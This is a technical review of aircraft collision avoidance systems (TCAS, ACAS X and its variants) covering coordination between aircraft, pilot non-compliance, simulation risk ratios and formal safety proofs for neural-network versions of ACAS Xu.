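
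Exact ties are rare, but two aircraft using ACAS X can also choose the same direction without one. In the ACAS X model, the ownship can respond to advisories, while the intruder accelerates at random. Because the model treats the two aircraft differently, swapping their positions does not always reverse the advisory in the table. When one aircraft is slightly higher, "climb" can score best for both. Asmar looked up a range of situations from both aircraft's viewpoints and found that, without communication, two aircraft using ACAS X did not always choose opposite directions.

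Asmar then forced the two aircraft to choose opposite advisories. The leader uses the table normally. The follower computes the encounter from the leader's position, looks up the leader's costs, and swaps each advisory for its opposite, so that the cost of a climb becomes the cost of a descent. If the leader's best choice is to climb, the follower's is to descend. Each aircraft needs only the other's address and position. Asmar removed one advisory, "maintain vertical rate", because it has no opposite.

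| Scheme | Risk ratio, perfect information | Risk ratio, sensor noise |
|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 0.0563 | 0.0548 |
| Mirrored lookup | 0.00863 | 0.0348 |
| Mirrored lookup and messages | 0.00407 | 0.00646 |
| Normal lookup and messages | 0.00195 | 0.00252 |

The mirrored lookup cut the risk by a factor of 6.5 with perfect information, but by only a little more than a third with ordinary sensor errors.

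Rounded altitudes, like old position reports, can mislead the collision avoidance systems on two aircraft. Transponders on modern aircraft report altitude in steps of 25 ft, so a leader at 10,012 ft and a follower at 10,005 ft may both report 10,000 ft. If each system uses its own exact altitude and the other aircraft's rounded one, each calculates that its own aircraft is higher. A table that tells the higher aircraft to climb will then make both climb.

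A message avoids this because the follower no longer has to predict the leader's choice. Noise still makes both aircraft's decisions somewhat worse, but it raised the risk ratio by only 29% with messages, compared with a fourfold increase with the mirrored lookup alone.

The mirrored lookup also performed worse than messages when information was perfect, even though the two aircraft were then guaranteed to choose opposite directions. Asmar attributes this to the follower acting on costs calculated for the leader's situation rather than its own. Two aircraft can move in opposite directions and still choose poor moments or climb rates. For the same reason, adding the mirrored lookup to the messages increased the risk.

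### Copied tables and copied neural networks

If every aircraft uses the same learned policy, two aircraft with identical observations will rank the same action highest, as they would with the ACAS X table, so they cannot reliably break an exact tie.

The ACAS X optimisation never included a second ACAS X aircraft, so nothing in it favoured compatible directions, whereas self-play rewards them. The risk ratio of 0.0533 therefore does not estimate how two copies of a learned policy would behave. They would probably coordinate better than two uncoordinated ACAS X aircraft, at least in the kind of traffic they trained in.

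The result with sensor noise is more worrying for learned policies, because a convention based on relative position only works if both aircraft have nearly the same estimate of that position. Training with errors may help, as it did for Zongo and colleagues' drones, but those drones act earlier than ACAS X and have time to correct a bad first move. Their success therefore doesn't show whether a learned climb-or-descend convention would still work with 25-ft altitude steps in the last 30 seconds, though this would be easy to test in a simulator.

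A learned policy could also use the messages. A network that scores each possible action can discard the upward ones when it receives "do not climb", as ACAS X does. It would not need to have trained with the sender, which could run any algorithm that follows the same protocol. ACAS X coordinated with TCAS in this way in Asmar's simulations. The network must still have a good option when a message rules out half of its actions, so its training should include messages that forbid its highest-scoring manoeuvre.

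The message sets only the direction of the manoeuvres and does not ensure that the other aircraft does its share to avoid a collision. ACAS X is less vulnerable to an unhelpful intruder than a policy trained by self-play, because its table assumes that the intruder may not help.

### Three or more aircraft

With several aircraft, TCAS and ACAS X still coordinate in pairs. Each system works out separately how it would avoid each threat and sends that threat a message based on the result. These messages can conflict. If aircraft A is to pass above C, B is to pass below C, and both have lower addresses than C, then C receives both "do not climb" and "do not descend". Asmar's version of ACAS X then has C level off, with a vertical rate of no more than 250 ft per minute either way, and C passes between the other two.

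The system must also combine its separate answers into one advisory. Asmar compares two methods with an example in which a lower cost is better:

| | No advisory | Climb | Descend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost against intruder 1 | 13 | 11 | 7 |
| Cost against intruder 2 | 15 | 0 | 8 |
| Sum | 28 | 11 | 15 |
| Worst case | 15 | 11 | 8 |

Adding the costs for the two intruders favours a climb, which is perfect against one and poor against the other. Taking the worst case favours a descent. Li and colleagues' agents started from this worst-case method.

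In simulated encounters between three ACAS X aircraft, the risk ratio was 0.0822 with the worst case and 0.0823 with the sum. With three TCAS aircraft, it was 0.0892. All three figures are more than 40 times the ratio of 0.00185 for two fully coordinated ACAS X aircraft. Only about 2% of the remaining NMACs with ACAS X were induced, so the main difficulty was finding manoeuvres that kept all three aircraft apart. Encounters between three or more aircraft are rare today. Asmar cites a search of nine months of radar data that found 3,803 of them, 95% with exactly three aircraft.

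In *Towards Scalable Collision Avoidance in Dense Airspaces with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Roux, Perotto and Picard (2025) simulated up to eight aircraft in a much simpler, two-dimensional model. All the aircraft fly at the same altitude and at 800 km/h. They start around a circle 45 km across, with random shifts of up to 5 km, and head for the centre, which they would reach in about 100 seconds. Every second, each aircraft either flies straight or turns left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. A pass within 500 ft counts as a near mid-air collision (NMAC).

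Every aircraft has the same table of costs for a single intruder. Roux and colleagues tried six ways of using it with several:

- Consider only the closest intruder.
- Consider only the closest intruder, and turn only if one's own number is lower than that intruder's.
- For each turn, take the worst cost against any intruder.
- Do the same, but reduce the costs of more distant intruders. One twice as far away as the closest counts for 37% as much.
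- Add up the costs against all intruders.
- Let each intruder "vote" for the best turn against it, with closer intruders counting for more.

The study ran 50,000 simulations for each method and number of aircraft. With two aircraft, none of the six methods produced a near mid-air collision (NMAC). With three or more, all six did, and the proportion of simulations with an NMAC grew with the number of aircraft. Adding the costs did worse than turning at random when there were more than three aircraft. Voting performed close to random turning with more than five aircraft, and the distance-weighted worst case did best with more than six.

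Roux and colleagues attribute the perfect record with two aircraft to the table, which was optimised for exactly that case. The geometry may also have helped. If the starting points were evenly spaced around the circle, as the added random shifts suggest, the two aircraft met almost head-on. In a head-on encounter, two aircraft move apart if both turn right, but not if both climb. Identical logic is much less of a problem for horizontal manoeuvres, so this result does not contradict Asmar's.

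The priority order reduced NMACs with three to five aircraft. With more, it was worse than ignoring priority, though still better than turning at random. One likely reason is that the aircraft with the highest number never turns. Another is that two aircraft may not be each other's closest intruder. Aircraft 2 may hold its course because its closest intruder is aircraft 1, while aircraft 1 is turning away from aircraft 3. In TCAS the follower has to manoeuvre in the opposite direction, while the lower-priority aircraft in this model does nothing, so the experiment does not test forced cooperation among many aircraft.

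It also does not show that the real ACAS X is worse than random. Roux and colleagues say that the official specification of ACAS Xu adds up the costs, but Katz and colleagues, who include developers of ACAS X, say that it uses the worst case. Asmar found hardly any difference between the two methods after adding a filter that ignored any intruder that would not cause an advisory by itself. Without such a filter, many distant aircraft can outweigh the dangerous one. The model's other simplifications, such as fixed speed and no climbs, remove most of the ways to escape a crowded encounter.

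Roux and colleagues conclude that aircraft should learn to avoid each other jointly, and they describe how such training could work. They did not train a policy, so their results show the limits of combining pairwise advice but not whether learning would do better.

### Turning left or right

ACAS Xu, the version for larger uncrewed aircraft, advises climbs and descents of 1,000 ft per minute, compared with 1,500 for TCAS. It chooses its vertical and horizontal advisories separately and may issue both at once, such as "turn left and climb".

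Katz and colleagues explain that whether two turns are compatible depends on the encounter. The aircraft should turn in opposite directions when one overtakes the other, but in the same direction, both left or both right, when they meet head-on. When their paths cross at an angle, the best combination is less clear. A rule that always forbids the other aircraft from turning the same way as the leader would be wrong in a head-on encounter. In ACAS Xu, the leader looks up its own turn, then uses a second table to choose whether to send "do not turn left" or "do not turn right".

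EUROCONTROL describes a message with separate vertical and horizontal parts. TCAS and ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for airliners, have no horizontal advisories, so they coordinate with ACAS Xu only vertically. The first advisory decides the directions, except that the leader may make the follower reverse if the follower chose its advisory less than three seconds ago and that advisory takes it through the leader's altitude. Presumably the follower has hardly moved by then, and passing without crossing altitudes is safer.

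A drone that receives only turn advisories may still need vertical coordination, as *Interoperability of Horizontal and Vertical Resolution Advisories* (Londner, 2015) explains. A drone near its maximum altitude may be unable to turn and keep climbing at the same time. Suppose an airliner above the drone has an advisory to continue descending and pass below it. If the drone then turns and loses height, both aircraft are descending.

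Londner simulated several million encounters under deliberately harsh conditions. Five seconds after receiving its first turn advisory, the drone changed its vertical rate towards the path the crewed aircraft was about to take, instead of turning. For comparison, the risk ratio against an ordinary aircraft with a transponder but no advisories was 0.030 for TCAS and 0.014 for ACAS Xa.

With TCAS, vertical changes of up to 500 ft per minute did not raise the risk above that baseline, but larger changes did. ACAS Xa performed better, though its risk also exceeded its own baseline in some cases. Londner then made the drone follow the crewed aircraft's message, levelling off if necessary. The risk ratio fell below the baseline for both systems in every setting, with no change to the crewed aircraft's system.

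### Small drones and the current standards

ACAS sXu, which is for small drones, does not coordinate manoeuvres in this way. The drones it is meant for carry neither a transponder nor an ADS-B transmitter, so TCAS, ACAS Xa and ACAS Xu cannot detect them, and the drone has to do all the avoiding. It detects crewed aircraft from their broadcasts, needs other sensors to detect aircraft that do not broadcast, and stays farther from crewed aircraft than from other small drones. Its autopilot normally begins the manoeuvre within a second.

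The airliner's system never issues an advisory against the drone, so the two will not respond to each other by manoeuvring in the same direction. But the airliner may still climb or descend to avoid a third aircraft, and it cannot warn the drone when it does. Two sXu drones could coordinate over a direct radio link, but EUROCONTROL noted in April 2025 that the link was not yet available. This falls short of the plan in *Concept of Operations for the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X* (Castle, 2012), in which each ACAS X variant was to coordinate with all the others.

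RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe write the standards for these systems. EUROCONTROL listed the following versions as current in April 2025:

| System | Advisories | Coordination with TCAS aircraft | RTCA standard | EUROCAE standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS II, version 7.1 | Vertical | Yes | DO-185B (2008) | ED-143 (2008) |
| ACAS Xa | Vertical | Yes | DO-385A (2023) | ED-256A (2023) |
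| ACAS Xu | Vertical and horizontal | Vertical only | DO-386 (2020) | ED-275 (2020) |
| ACAS sXu | Vertical and horizontal | None | DO-396 (2022) | None |

ACAS Xu and ACAS sXu have standards, but neither was approved for European airspace when EUROCONTROL published its guide. An industry report announced in EUROCAE's *New Publication* (2024) examined whether sXu could be used there. European Union (2025) rules require large airliners to carry TCAS version 7.1 or ACAS Xa, but exempt uncrewed aircraft.

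The standards for TCAS and ACAS X include the decision logic, as pseudocode or program code. DO-365, a standard for drones, sets performance requirements for detecting and avoiding traffic without prescribing how to meet them, according to the summary of the ACAS Xu standard in the GlobalSpec catalogue. A companion document, DO-382, is meant to ensure that a new collision avoidance system does not degrade those already in use. A learned system would presumably have to meet the same requirement.

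ACAS Xa can send its coordination messages by ADS-B to aircraft that lack the usual receiver, and aircraft can announce which coordination schemes they support. But a drone manufacturer may use its own algorithm and leave these messages out. EUROCONTROL warns that the manoeuvres of such systems may not be compatible with those of TCAS and ACAS X.

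## Simulations of ACAS X with unequipped intruders and pilots who do not comply

The optimisation behind the ACAS X table treats every intruder as unequipped, and ACAS X uses coordination messages only during flight. Self-play, by contrast, trains a policy only with intruders that cooperate. Simulations of ACAS X show how much treating intruders as unequipped reduces safety when both crews comply, and how much it improves safety when one does not.

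### An intruder that may drift either way

In the version Asmar tested, the simulated intruder takes a new random vertical acceleration every second, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3 ft/s². The effects add up, and after 25 seconds about one initially level intruder in twenty will have moved more than 420 ft up or down. An airliner that responds to a climb advisory in the standard way rises about 460 ft in the same time. The optimisation therefore gives the most weight to an intruder that neither climbs nor descends, and a small, equal weight to each of the other two cases.

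An advisory scores well only if it works against most of these possibilities, so it usually has to provide enough separation by itself. This is close to the solo plan, in which the ownship makes the whole 600 ft move. ACAS X also repeats the lookup every second with new estimates of the intruder's altitude and vertical rate. If the intruder starts to move the wrong way, the scores change, and the system can strengthen or reverse its advisory.

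The drawback is that the table does not account for the intruder's help in avoiding a collision, even though intruders often do help. If the intruder also has ACAS X and its crew complies, a later or milder advisory might have been enough. Asmar measured the loss from ignoring this help by building a table that accounts for it.

### A table that expects cooperation

Asmar started with the original table and recomputed it for an intruder that follows the original table's advice. In each later round, the intruder followed the newest table, for seven rounds in all. The method resembles the level-k reasoning of Musavi and colleagues' simulated pilots. An exact version would have to track the intruder's current advisory, which would make the table much larger. Asmar instead had the intruder respond immediately but with an eighth of the normal acceleration, to make up for the missing delay.

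The table below gives risk ratios. Against another ACAS X aircraft, both versions also used the full coordination scheme.

| Intruder | Original table | Iterated table | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X, crew complies | 0.00185 | 0.00173 | 6.5% lower |
| No avoidance system, reports altitude in 25-ft steps | 0.0150 | 0.0162 | 8% higher |
| No avoidance system, reports altitude in 100-ft steps | 0.0208 | 0.0260 | 25% higher |

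The percentages understate how much worse the iterated table does against unequipped aircraft, because the risk from those aircraft is higher to begin with. In traffic that would produce 10,000 NMACs with no avoidance system, the iterated table prevents about one more NMAC than the original if every intruder is a compliant ACAS X aircraft, but allows 12 more if every intruder is unequipped and reports altitude in 25-ft steps. In a mixture of the two, the iterated table is better only if compliant ACAS X aircraft account for more than about 91% of the potential NMACs.

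Reversals against unequipped aircraft with 25-ft reporting also nearly doubled, from 4.5 to 8.9 per 10,000 encounters, presumably because the ownship more often had to abandon a manoeuvre that relied on the intruder.

### A pilot who may respond late

The response of the ownship's pilot is also uncertain. Earlier versions of the optimisation assumed that the pilot responds to every advisory in the same way. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer (2011), in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, instead modelled a pilot who responds at random times.

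After a first advisory, the pilot has a one-in-six chance each second of starting to respond. The average delay is five seconds, but 17% of pilots respond immediately and 13% still have not responded after ten seconds. If the advisory then changes, the chance of following the new one is one in four. In the simpler of the model's two versions, a pilot who does not follow the new advisory stops following any advisory. In the other, the pilot keeps following the old one and may continue descending for several seconds after hearing "climb".

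The system cannot observe the pilot's decision, so it uses the aircraft's vertical rate to estimate the probability that the pilot is following a given advisory. In one simulated encounter, this probability took ten seconds to reach 95% after the pilot began responding.

Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer simulated half a million encounters with an unequipped intruder and no sensor errors. The table gives NMACs per 100,000 encounters. The random-response column uses the simpler version of the pilot model.

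| Simulated pilot | Table built for a fixed response | Table built for a random response | TCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always responds on schedule | 5.8 | 5.9 | 11.3 |
| Random delay, carries on with the old advisory | 9.3 | 6.5 | 20.6 |
| Random delay, may stop following any advisory | 14.0 | 7.2 | 26.9 |

Allowing for an erratic pilot halved the NMACs when the pilot was most erratic and made almost no difference when he was punctual. It also raised the share of encounters with an alert from 11.5% to 12.9%, still far below TCAS's 47.5%. The table built on the other version of the model may have performed worse with the punctual pilot. It had 7.3 NMACs, but the standard errors average about 10% of the estimates, so part of that difference could be chance.

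A designer of learned agents could do something similar by delaying or dropping instructions at random during training. These results suggest that the agent need not perform much worse when pilots respond promptly. But training a neural network may produce a worse compromise than the ACAS X method, which computes a near-optimal table for its model.

### When one crew does not respond

An intruder whose crew ignores an advisory still sends coordination messages through its avoidance system, unlike an unequipped intruder. Asmar simulated two aircraft that carried the same system. In some runs one crew responded two seconds later than normal, and in others one crew never responded.

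| Crew behaviour | TCAS | ACAS X | ACAS X with iterated table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both respond normally | 0.00254 | 0.00185 | 0.00173 |
| Leader's crew is two seconds late | 0.00572 | 0.00488 | 0.00515 |
| Follower's crew is two seconds late | 0.00530 | 0.00472 | 0.00604 |
| Leader's crew never responds | 0.0576 | 0.0267 | 0.0296 |
| Follower's crew never responds | 0.0398 | 0.0219 | 0.0242 |

ACAS X had a lower risk ratio than TCAS in every row, and about half the risk when one crew did nothing. But even with ACAS X, one unresponsive crew multiplied the risk by 12 to 14. A two-second delay alone multiplied it by more than 2.5, a larger proportional increase than for TCAS.

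The iterated table lost its small advantage over the original table when either crew responded late. Averaged over leader and follower, it did worse than the original by 0.0026 when one crew did not respond, and better by 0.00012 when both complied. If every aircraft carried ACAS X, the original table would be safer once one crew failed to respond in more than about 4% of encounters. Radar records suggest that the rate of non-compliance is well above that.

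Outcomes were worse when the leader's crew did nothing than when the follower's crew did nothing, probably because the leader's message still restricts the follower. Suppose the leader's system advises a climb and sends "do not climb" to the follower, but the leader's crew stays level. The follower is not allowed to reverse into a climb, even if climbing has become the best way to avoid a collision. The leader has more freedom when the follower's crew does not respond, although the ACAS X leader delays some changes of direction to give the other crew time.

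An aircraft that announces a manoeuvre and does not make it may be more dangerous than one with no system. ACAS X had a risk ratio of 0.0150 against an unequipped aircraft with 25-ft reporting, compared with 0.0219 and 0.0267 against an unresponsive crew. The comparison is rough because the two sets of encounters differ. For instance, the equipped aircraft all flew at 100 knots or more, while the unequipped ones could be slower. Rerunning the same encounters with the second aircraft's system switched off would test this directly.

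None of these crews flew the opposite of their advisory. That form of non-compliance is more dangerous, and reversing the ownship's advisory may be the only remedy. The designers of ACAS X limited such reversals for the pilots' sake. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that an early version reversed nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter it issued ten reversals in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The designers raised the penalty for reversals and made the penalty for a second one infinite. The tuned system could therefore reverse once in response to an intruder's wrong move, but could not reverse again if the intruder kept changing direction.

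### What the standard pilot leaves out

Most simulations of TCAS and ACAS X use a standard pilot model defined by the International Civil Aviation Organization. The modeled pilot starts to respond 5 seconds after the first advisory and accelerates vertically at a quarter of gravity, which takes the aircraft from level flight to a climb of 1,500 ft per minute in about 3 seconds. The pilot responds faster to later advisories and accelerates harder when an advisory reverses direction.

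*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains that TCAS chooses its advisories using the same five-second delay and quarter-g acceleration as the standard pilot model. A simulation with the standard pilot therefore tests TCAS with the pilot response it was designed for. European researchers also have a "typical" pilot model that covers a broader range of observed responses, according to the *SESAR Solution 11-A1 Contextual Note* (SESAR Joint Undertaking, 2019).

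Validation studies usually allow for non-compliance by running the encounters twice, once with both crews responding and once with one crew doing nothing, and taking a weighted average. With 10% non-response, Asmar's ACAS X figures would give 0.9 × 0.00185 + 0.1 × 0.0243, or about 0.004. This leaves out encounters in which neither crew responds. If each crew independently ignores 10% of advisories, both do so in 1% of encounters, and the system then has no effect. The calculation becomes

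0.81 × 0.00185 + 0.18 × 0.0243 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.016

The result is almost four times as high, and nearly two-thirds of it comes from the 1% of encounters in which both crews do nothing. Crews often ignore an advisory because they can see the other aircraft, so real refusals may be less dangerous than this.

*What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* (2023), a study from the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, simulated such pilots directly. It used sets of 50,000 encounters, ran each encounter 20 times with random sensor errors and random responses, and gave both aircraft either TCAS or a development version of ACAS Xa. In encounters that would have ended in an NMAC without a system, the share that still did so depended on the pilots:

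- With standard pilots, it was at most 0.4%.
- With "stubborn" pilots, who ignored the first advisory 10% of the time and then ignored all later ones, it was between 1.0% and 2.1%.
- With pilots who also ignored 10% of first advisories but usually followed a later one, it was between 0.1% and 0.9%.

The difference between pilots who never complied and pilots who reconsidered was far larger than the difference between TCAS and ACAS Xa. A second advisory can therefore resolve many encounters if the crew follows it.

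The study also simulated pilots who always responded, but with varying delay and strength. In encounters with turns or changes in vertical rate, this variation raised the NMAC probability by 13% to 30% for TCAS and by 34% to 600% for ACAS Xa. The largest increase was from a very low baseline. Still, a system closely optimised for a model may be more sensitive to departures from that model, and the same could be true of a learned policy.

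Small sensor errors can also determine whether an NMAC occurs when one crew ignores its advisories. In one such encounter, both aircraft flew straight. Across 20 runs with slightly different errors, TCAS failed to prevent an NMAC 13 times and ACAS Xa 5 times. In one TCAS run, the responding aircraft climbed and passed with 1,380 ft of vertical separation. In another, it was advised to keep descending and passed with 53 ft. With outcomes this varied, a single run could give a misleading picture of how well TCAS handles the encounter.

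An autopilot that flies the advisory removes much of this variation on its own aircraft, though a pilot may still be flying the intruder. In a validation published by the SESAR Joint Undertaking, automatic responses made TCAS safer at every assumed level of equipage and compliance, as long as the delay was 4 seconds or less.

### ACAS X and TCAS in the same traffic

Asmar also tested pairs in which one aircraft had ACAS X, the other had TCAS, and both crews complied. The result depended slightly on which aircraft was the leader.

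| Leader | Follower | Risk ratio | Induced risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X | ACAS X | 0.00185 | 0.00101 |
| TCAS | ACAS X | 0.00209 | 0.00105 |
| TCAS | TCAS | 0.00254 | 0.00054 |
| ACAS X | TCAS | 0.00259 | 0.00152 |

Mixed pairs had an average risk of 0.00234, slightly lower than that of two TCAS aircraft. When an ACAS X leader met a TCAS follower, however, induced NMACs were nearly three times as common as with two TCAS aircraft, although the total risk was about the same. Asmar notes that the aviation community regards an induced NMAC as worse than an unresolved one.

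Two ACAS X aircraft that exchanged no messages had a risk ratio of 0.0533, more than 20 times that of two aircraft running different algorithms with a shared protocol. This comparison is the more useful one for learned agents. A company that wants its drones to be compatible with a rival's may gain more from agreeing on a message protocol than from sharing its policy.

European simulations also found ACAS X safer than TCAS. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) used encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours, generated from 12 million hours of radar data. ACAS Xa was 16% to 24% safer than TCAS when pilots followed their advisories, and about 47% safer when one pilot did not. It also issued about 60% fewer advisories. Asmar found safety gains of 27% with compliant crews and 45% to 54% with one unresponsive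 crew. The agreement is encouraging because the studies used different traffic and versions of ACAS X almost a decade apart. One would expect a larger gain with an unresponsive crew from a table that does not rely on the intruder, though ACAS X differs from TCAS in many other ways.

However, EUROCONTROL found TCAS slightly more effective between 5,000 and 13,500 ft when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system and both crews complied. The Dutch encounters all took place at 12,000 ft, which may help explain why TCAS sometimes did better in them. They also included many aircraft that turned and changed vertical rate at the same time, which is uncommon in real traffic.

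### Aircraft that cannot climb as told

A light aircraft that complies with an advisory may still look unresponsive because it climbs slowly. An aircraft climbing at 1,500 ft per minute, the rate TCAS usually requires, gains 300 ft in 12 seconds, but one that can climb at only 500 ft per minute needs 36 seconds. In *Collision avoidance for general aviation*, Billingsley, Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011) applied the ACAS X method to this problem by including the performance limits of light aircraft in the model.

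The optimised logic was safer than both TCAS and a simple scheme in which the light aircraft climbs or descends to suit the other aircraft's advisory. This was true in encounters with light aircraft and with faster ones. The optimised logic also gave the light aircraft's pilot fewer alerts and reversals than TCAS.

A TCAS-equipped airliner was slightly more likely to reverse its own advisory when it met a light aircraft using the optimised system. Billingsley and colleagues had heavily penalised reversals by the light aircraft, so the airliner may sometimes have had to reverse instead. A test that recorded only the new system's alerts would not have shown this increase.

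A light aircraft can also change its vertical rate unexpectedly at a bad moment for an airliner. Londner points out that the simulations of drones climbing or descending into an airliner's path apply equally to low-performance light aircraft.

### A third aircraft without a system

Asmar's three-aircraft simulations show how one unequipped aircraft can spoil a manoeuvre that two equipped aircraft have coordinated. All crews complied.

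| Aircraft in the encounter | TCAS risk ratio | ACAS X risk ratio | TCAS induced | ACAS X induced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One equipped, two unequipped | 0.120 | 0.0934 | 0.0171 | 0.0143 |
| Two equipped, one unequipped | 0.113 | 0.101 | 0.0126 | 0.0150 |
| Three equipped | 0.0892 | 0.0822 | 0.00368 | 0.00172 |

The top row counts only NMACs that involve the equipped aircraft, so it is not fully comparable with the others. The other two rows show that removing the system from one aircraft raised the total ACAS X risk by 23% but made induced NMACs almost nine times as common. Many of these induced NMACs happened when an aircraft avoided its equipped neighbour by moving towards the unequipped one.

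Levelling off was often involved. An aircraft can pass safely between two intruders if both have ACAS X, because they move apart. If neither has a collision avoidance system, they don't make room, and the gap may be too small.

Asmar therefore added a rule that forbids the level-off when an unequipped intruder is too close vertically and is not moving away fast enough. In one example, with limits of 150 ft and 250 ft per minute, the ownship kept descending and passed clear of both intruders, whereas without the rule it first levelled off between them. The rule applies only to unequipped intruders, so it gives no protection against an equipped aircraft whose crew keeps it level.

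Mixing TCAS and ACAS X again changed the kind of failure. With three equipped aircraft, every mixture had a total risk ratio between the ratio for three TCAS aircraft and the ratio for three ACAS X aircraft. But in five of the six mixtures, induced NMACs were more common than with three TCAS or three ACAS X aircraft. The worst mixture had an induced risk ratio of 0.0065, compared with 0.00368 for three TCAS aircraft. When the third aircraft was unequipped, the total risk for a mixed pair was also between that for two TCAS aircraft and that for two ACAS X aircraft, and induced NMACs were no more common than with two ACAS X aircraft.

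Asmar also simulated groups of 3 to 10 aircraft flying towards a common point, which they would reach in 40 seconds. ACAS X did much better than TCAS with more than three aircraft. But every aircraft in a group had the same system and a compliant crew, so the simulations tested crowding but not mixed traffic.

### What encounter simulations measure

The risk ratios for ACAS X come mostly from encounter models. The American model that Holland and colleagues describe uses nine months of radar data to capture how altitudes, speeds, turns and vertical rates occur together in real traffic, then generates millions of new encounters with the same patterns. Each encounter covers roughly the last minute before two aircraft pass. The simulator runs each encounter with and without the avoidance system, so any difference in the outcome is due to the system and the simulated crews.

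This lets researchers see very rare failures and compare two systems fairly. But a model built from radar tracks of airliners and light aircraft cannot represent drone routes that do not yet exist, or show whether a manoeuvre leads to another conflict two minutes later. The researcher also has to choose how the crews behave.

Risk ratios for the same system also vary between studies. In 500,000 encounters from the American model, MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) found a risk ratio of 0.0159 for TCAS version 7.1 when both crews responded. Asmar found a ratio of 0.00254 for two compliant TCAS aircraft, about a sixth of that. The choice of encounters and error models can evidently affect the risk ratio more than the choice between TCAS and ACAS X, so only comparisons within one study are reliable.

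These figures are even harder to compare with NMAC counts for learned agents. Aziz and Wei's best policy had 0.002 NMACs per episode, but without a baseline in uncontrolled traffic, that count does not give a risk ratio, even though it is numerically close to the risk ratio of 0.00185 for two coordinated ACAS X aircraft. The learned policy's risk ratio would be 0.001 if the same traffic without control produced 2 NMACs per episode, but 0.2 if it produced 0.01.

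The NMAC thresholds also differ. Running a learned policy through the ACAS X encounters would not make the results comparable, because those encounters start about a minute before the closest approach, which is too late for an agent that works by changing speed in 5-knot steps. A fair comparison would need longer encounters, a run without any control, and the same unresponsive crews for both systems.

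## What formal proofs assume about the intruder

Even very large simulations can miss rare failures. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, ran batches of 1.5 million random encounters between aircraft converging in altitude and found an average of 0.07 near mid-air collisions (NMACs) per batch. Most batches contained none, even though the system can fail in such encounters. A formal proof covers every encounter its assumptions allow, however unlikely, but the assumptions about the intruder are often the most restrictive.

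### From single outputs to whole encounters

*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) reports that the full ACAS Xu table takes up more than 2 GB, too much for older avionics. Researchers therefore trained 45 neural networks, which together take up about 3 MB, to imitate the table of an early prototype. Once a second, one of the networks scores five advisories: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or no turn.

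The simplest proofs concern only a network's inputs and outputs. For example, a proof might show that the network always commands a turn when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. *UR4NNV* (2024) describes ten such properties used to test these networks. A solver can prove such a property for every input in a range, but this does not rule out a collision. A network that alternated between left and right turns every second would satisfy the example property each time, while the aircraft flew roughly straight on. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, call these properties sanity checks.

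A closed-loop proof also includes how the aircraft move. Julian and Kochenderfer use reachability analysis, which works forward from the start of an encounter:

1. Divide all the possible situations into small cells, and mark the cells in which an encounter can begin.
2. For each marked cell, list every advisory that the network could give anywhere inside it.
3. For each of those advisories, calculate everywhere the two aircraft could be one second later, given limits on how each may move.
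4. Mark every cell that overlaps with the result, and repeat from step 2.

If the marked cells stop changing and none contains an NMAC, no NMAC can happen under the assumed limits. This result is reliable because the method rounds outwards at each step. The rounding can also mark situations that could never occur, so an "unsafe" result may be a false alarm.

Bak and Tran work backwards instead. They start from every possible NMAC and find the situations that could have led to it one second earlier, then two, until they run out of predecessors or reach one where the intruder was still out of range. To keep the number of cases finite, they round the networks' inputs to a grid, at first 500 ft for position, 100 ft/s for speed and 1.5 degrees for heading. A successful proof covers only this rounded version, but they can replay a failure on the original networks to check whether it is real.

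### Collisions under ideal conditions

Bak and Tran evaluated the 45 networks under favorable assumptions. The sensors were perfect, the ownship followed each advisory exactly and immediately, its turns were ideal, and the intruder flew straight at constant speed. The search still found NMACs, usually within a minute, and these NMACs also occurred when Bak and Tran replayed the scenarios on the original networks.

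In one case, a fast intruder was approaching from behind and the ownship was already moving clear of its path. The system turned the ownship back into that path and induced a near mid-air collision (NMAC), even though the intruder did nothing unexpected.

In another case, the system commanded a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, at about 60,000 ft, but the slow ownship still did not get clear. Bak and Tran suggest a longer range or a "do not turn" advisory. The ownship's lack of agility probably does not fully explain the failure. At 100 ft/s, the lowest speed the system covers, an ownship turning at 3 degrees per second moves 500 ft to the side of a head-on intruder's path in about 14 seconds, while even the fastest intruder needs more than 45 seconds to arrive.

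Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe for an ownship flying at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s (roughly 590 to 710 knots), which is faster than an airliner. They found a near mid-air collision at 964 ft/s with the original networks.

These networks imitate an early research prototype. They are not the certified system or the logic in the published ACAS Xu standard, so their failures are not evidence of a fault in either. The failures do show that a network can imitate a table closely and still fail in encounters that should be easy.

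Clavière and colleagues obtained a partial safety proof for the same neural design. They assumed that both aircraft were at the same altitude, with the ownship flying at 700 ft/s and the intruder flying in a straight line at 600 ft/s. After 12 days of computing, they had proved the system safe for 90.3% of starting situations. Some of the remaining situations may also be safe. Intruders approaching from the left or right were the hardest cases, and the proof covered only about 75% of them.

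### Which intruders the proofs allow

Julian and Kochenderfer built two open-source systems inspired by early versions of ACAS X. VerticalCAS advises climbs and descents, and HorizontalCAS advises turns. They first computed a table of advice for each system, assuming an intruder that manoeuvred at random within certain limits, and then trained neural networks to imitate the tables. The proofs assume much tighter limits on the intruder's movement than the tables do.

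| System | Intruder used to compute the advice | Intruder allowed in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| VerticalCAS | Accelerates vertically at up to 4 ft/s² | Stays level |
| HorizontalCAS, original networks | Turns at up to 1 degree per second | Flies straight at 185 ft/s |
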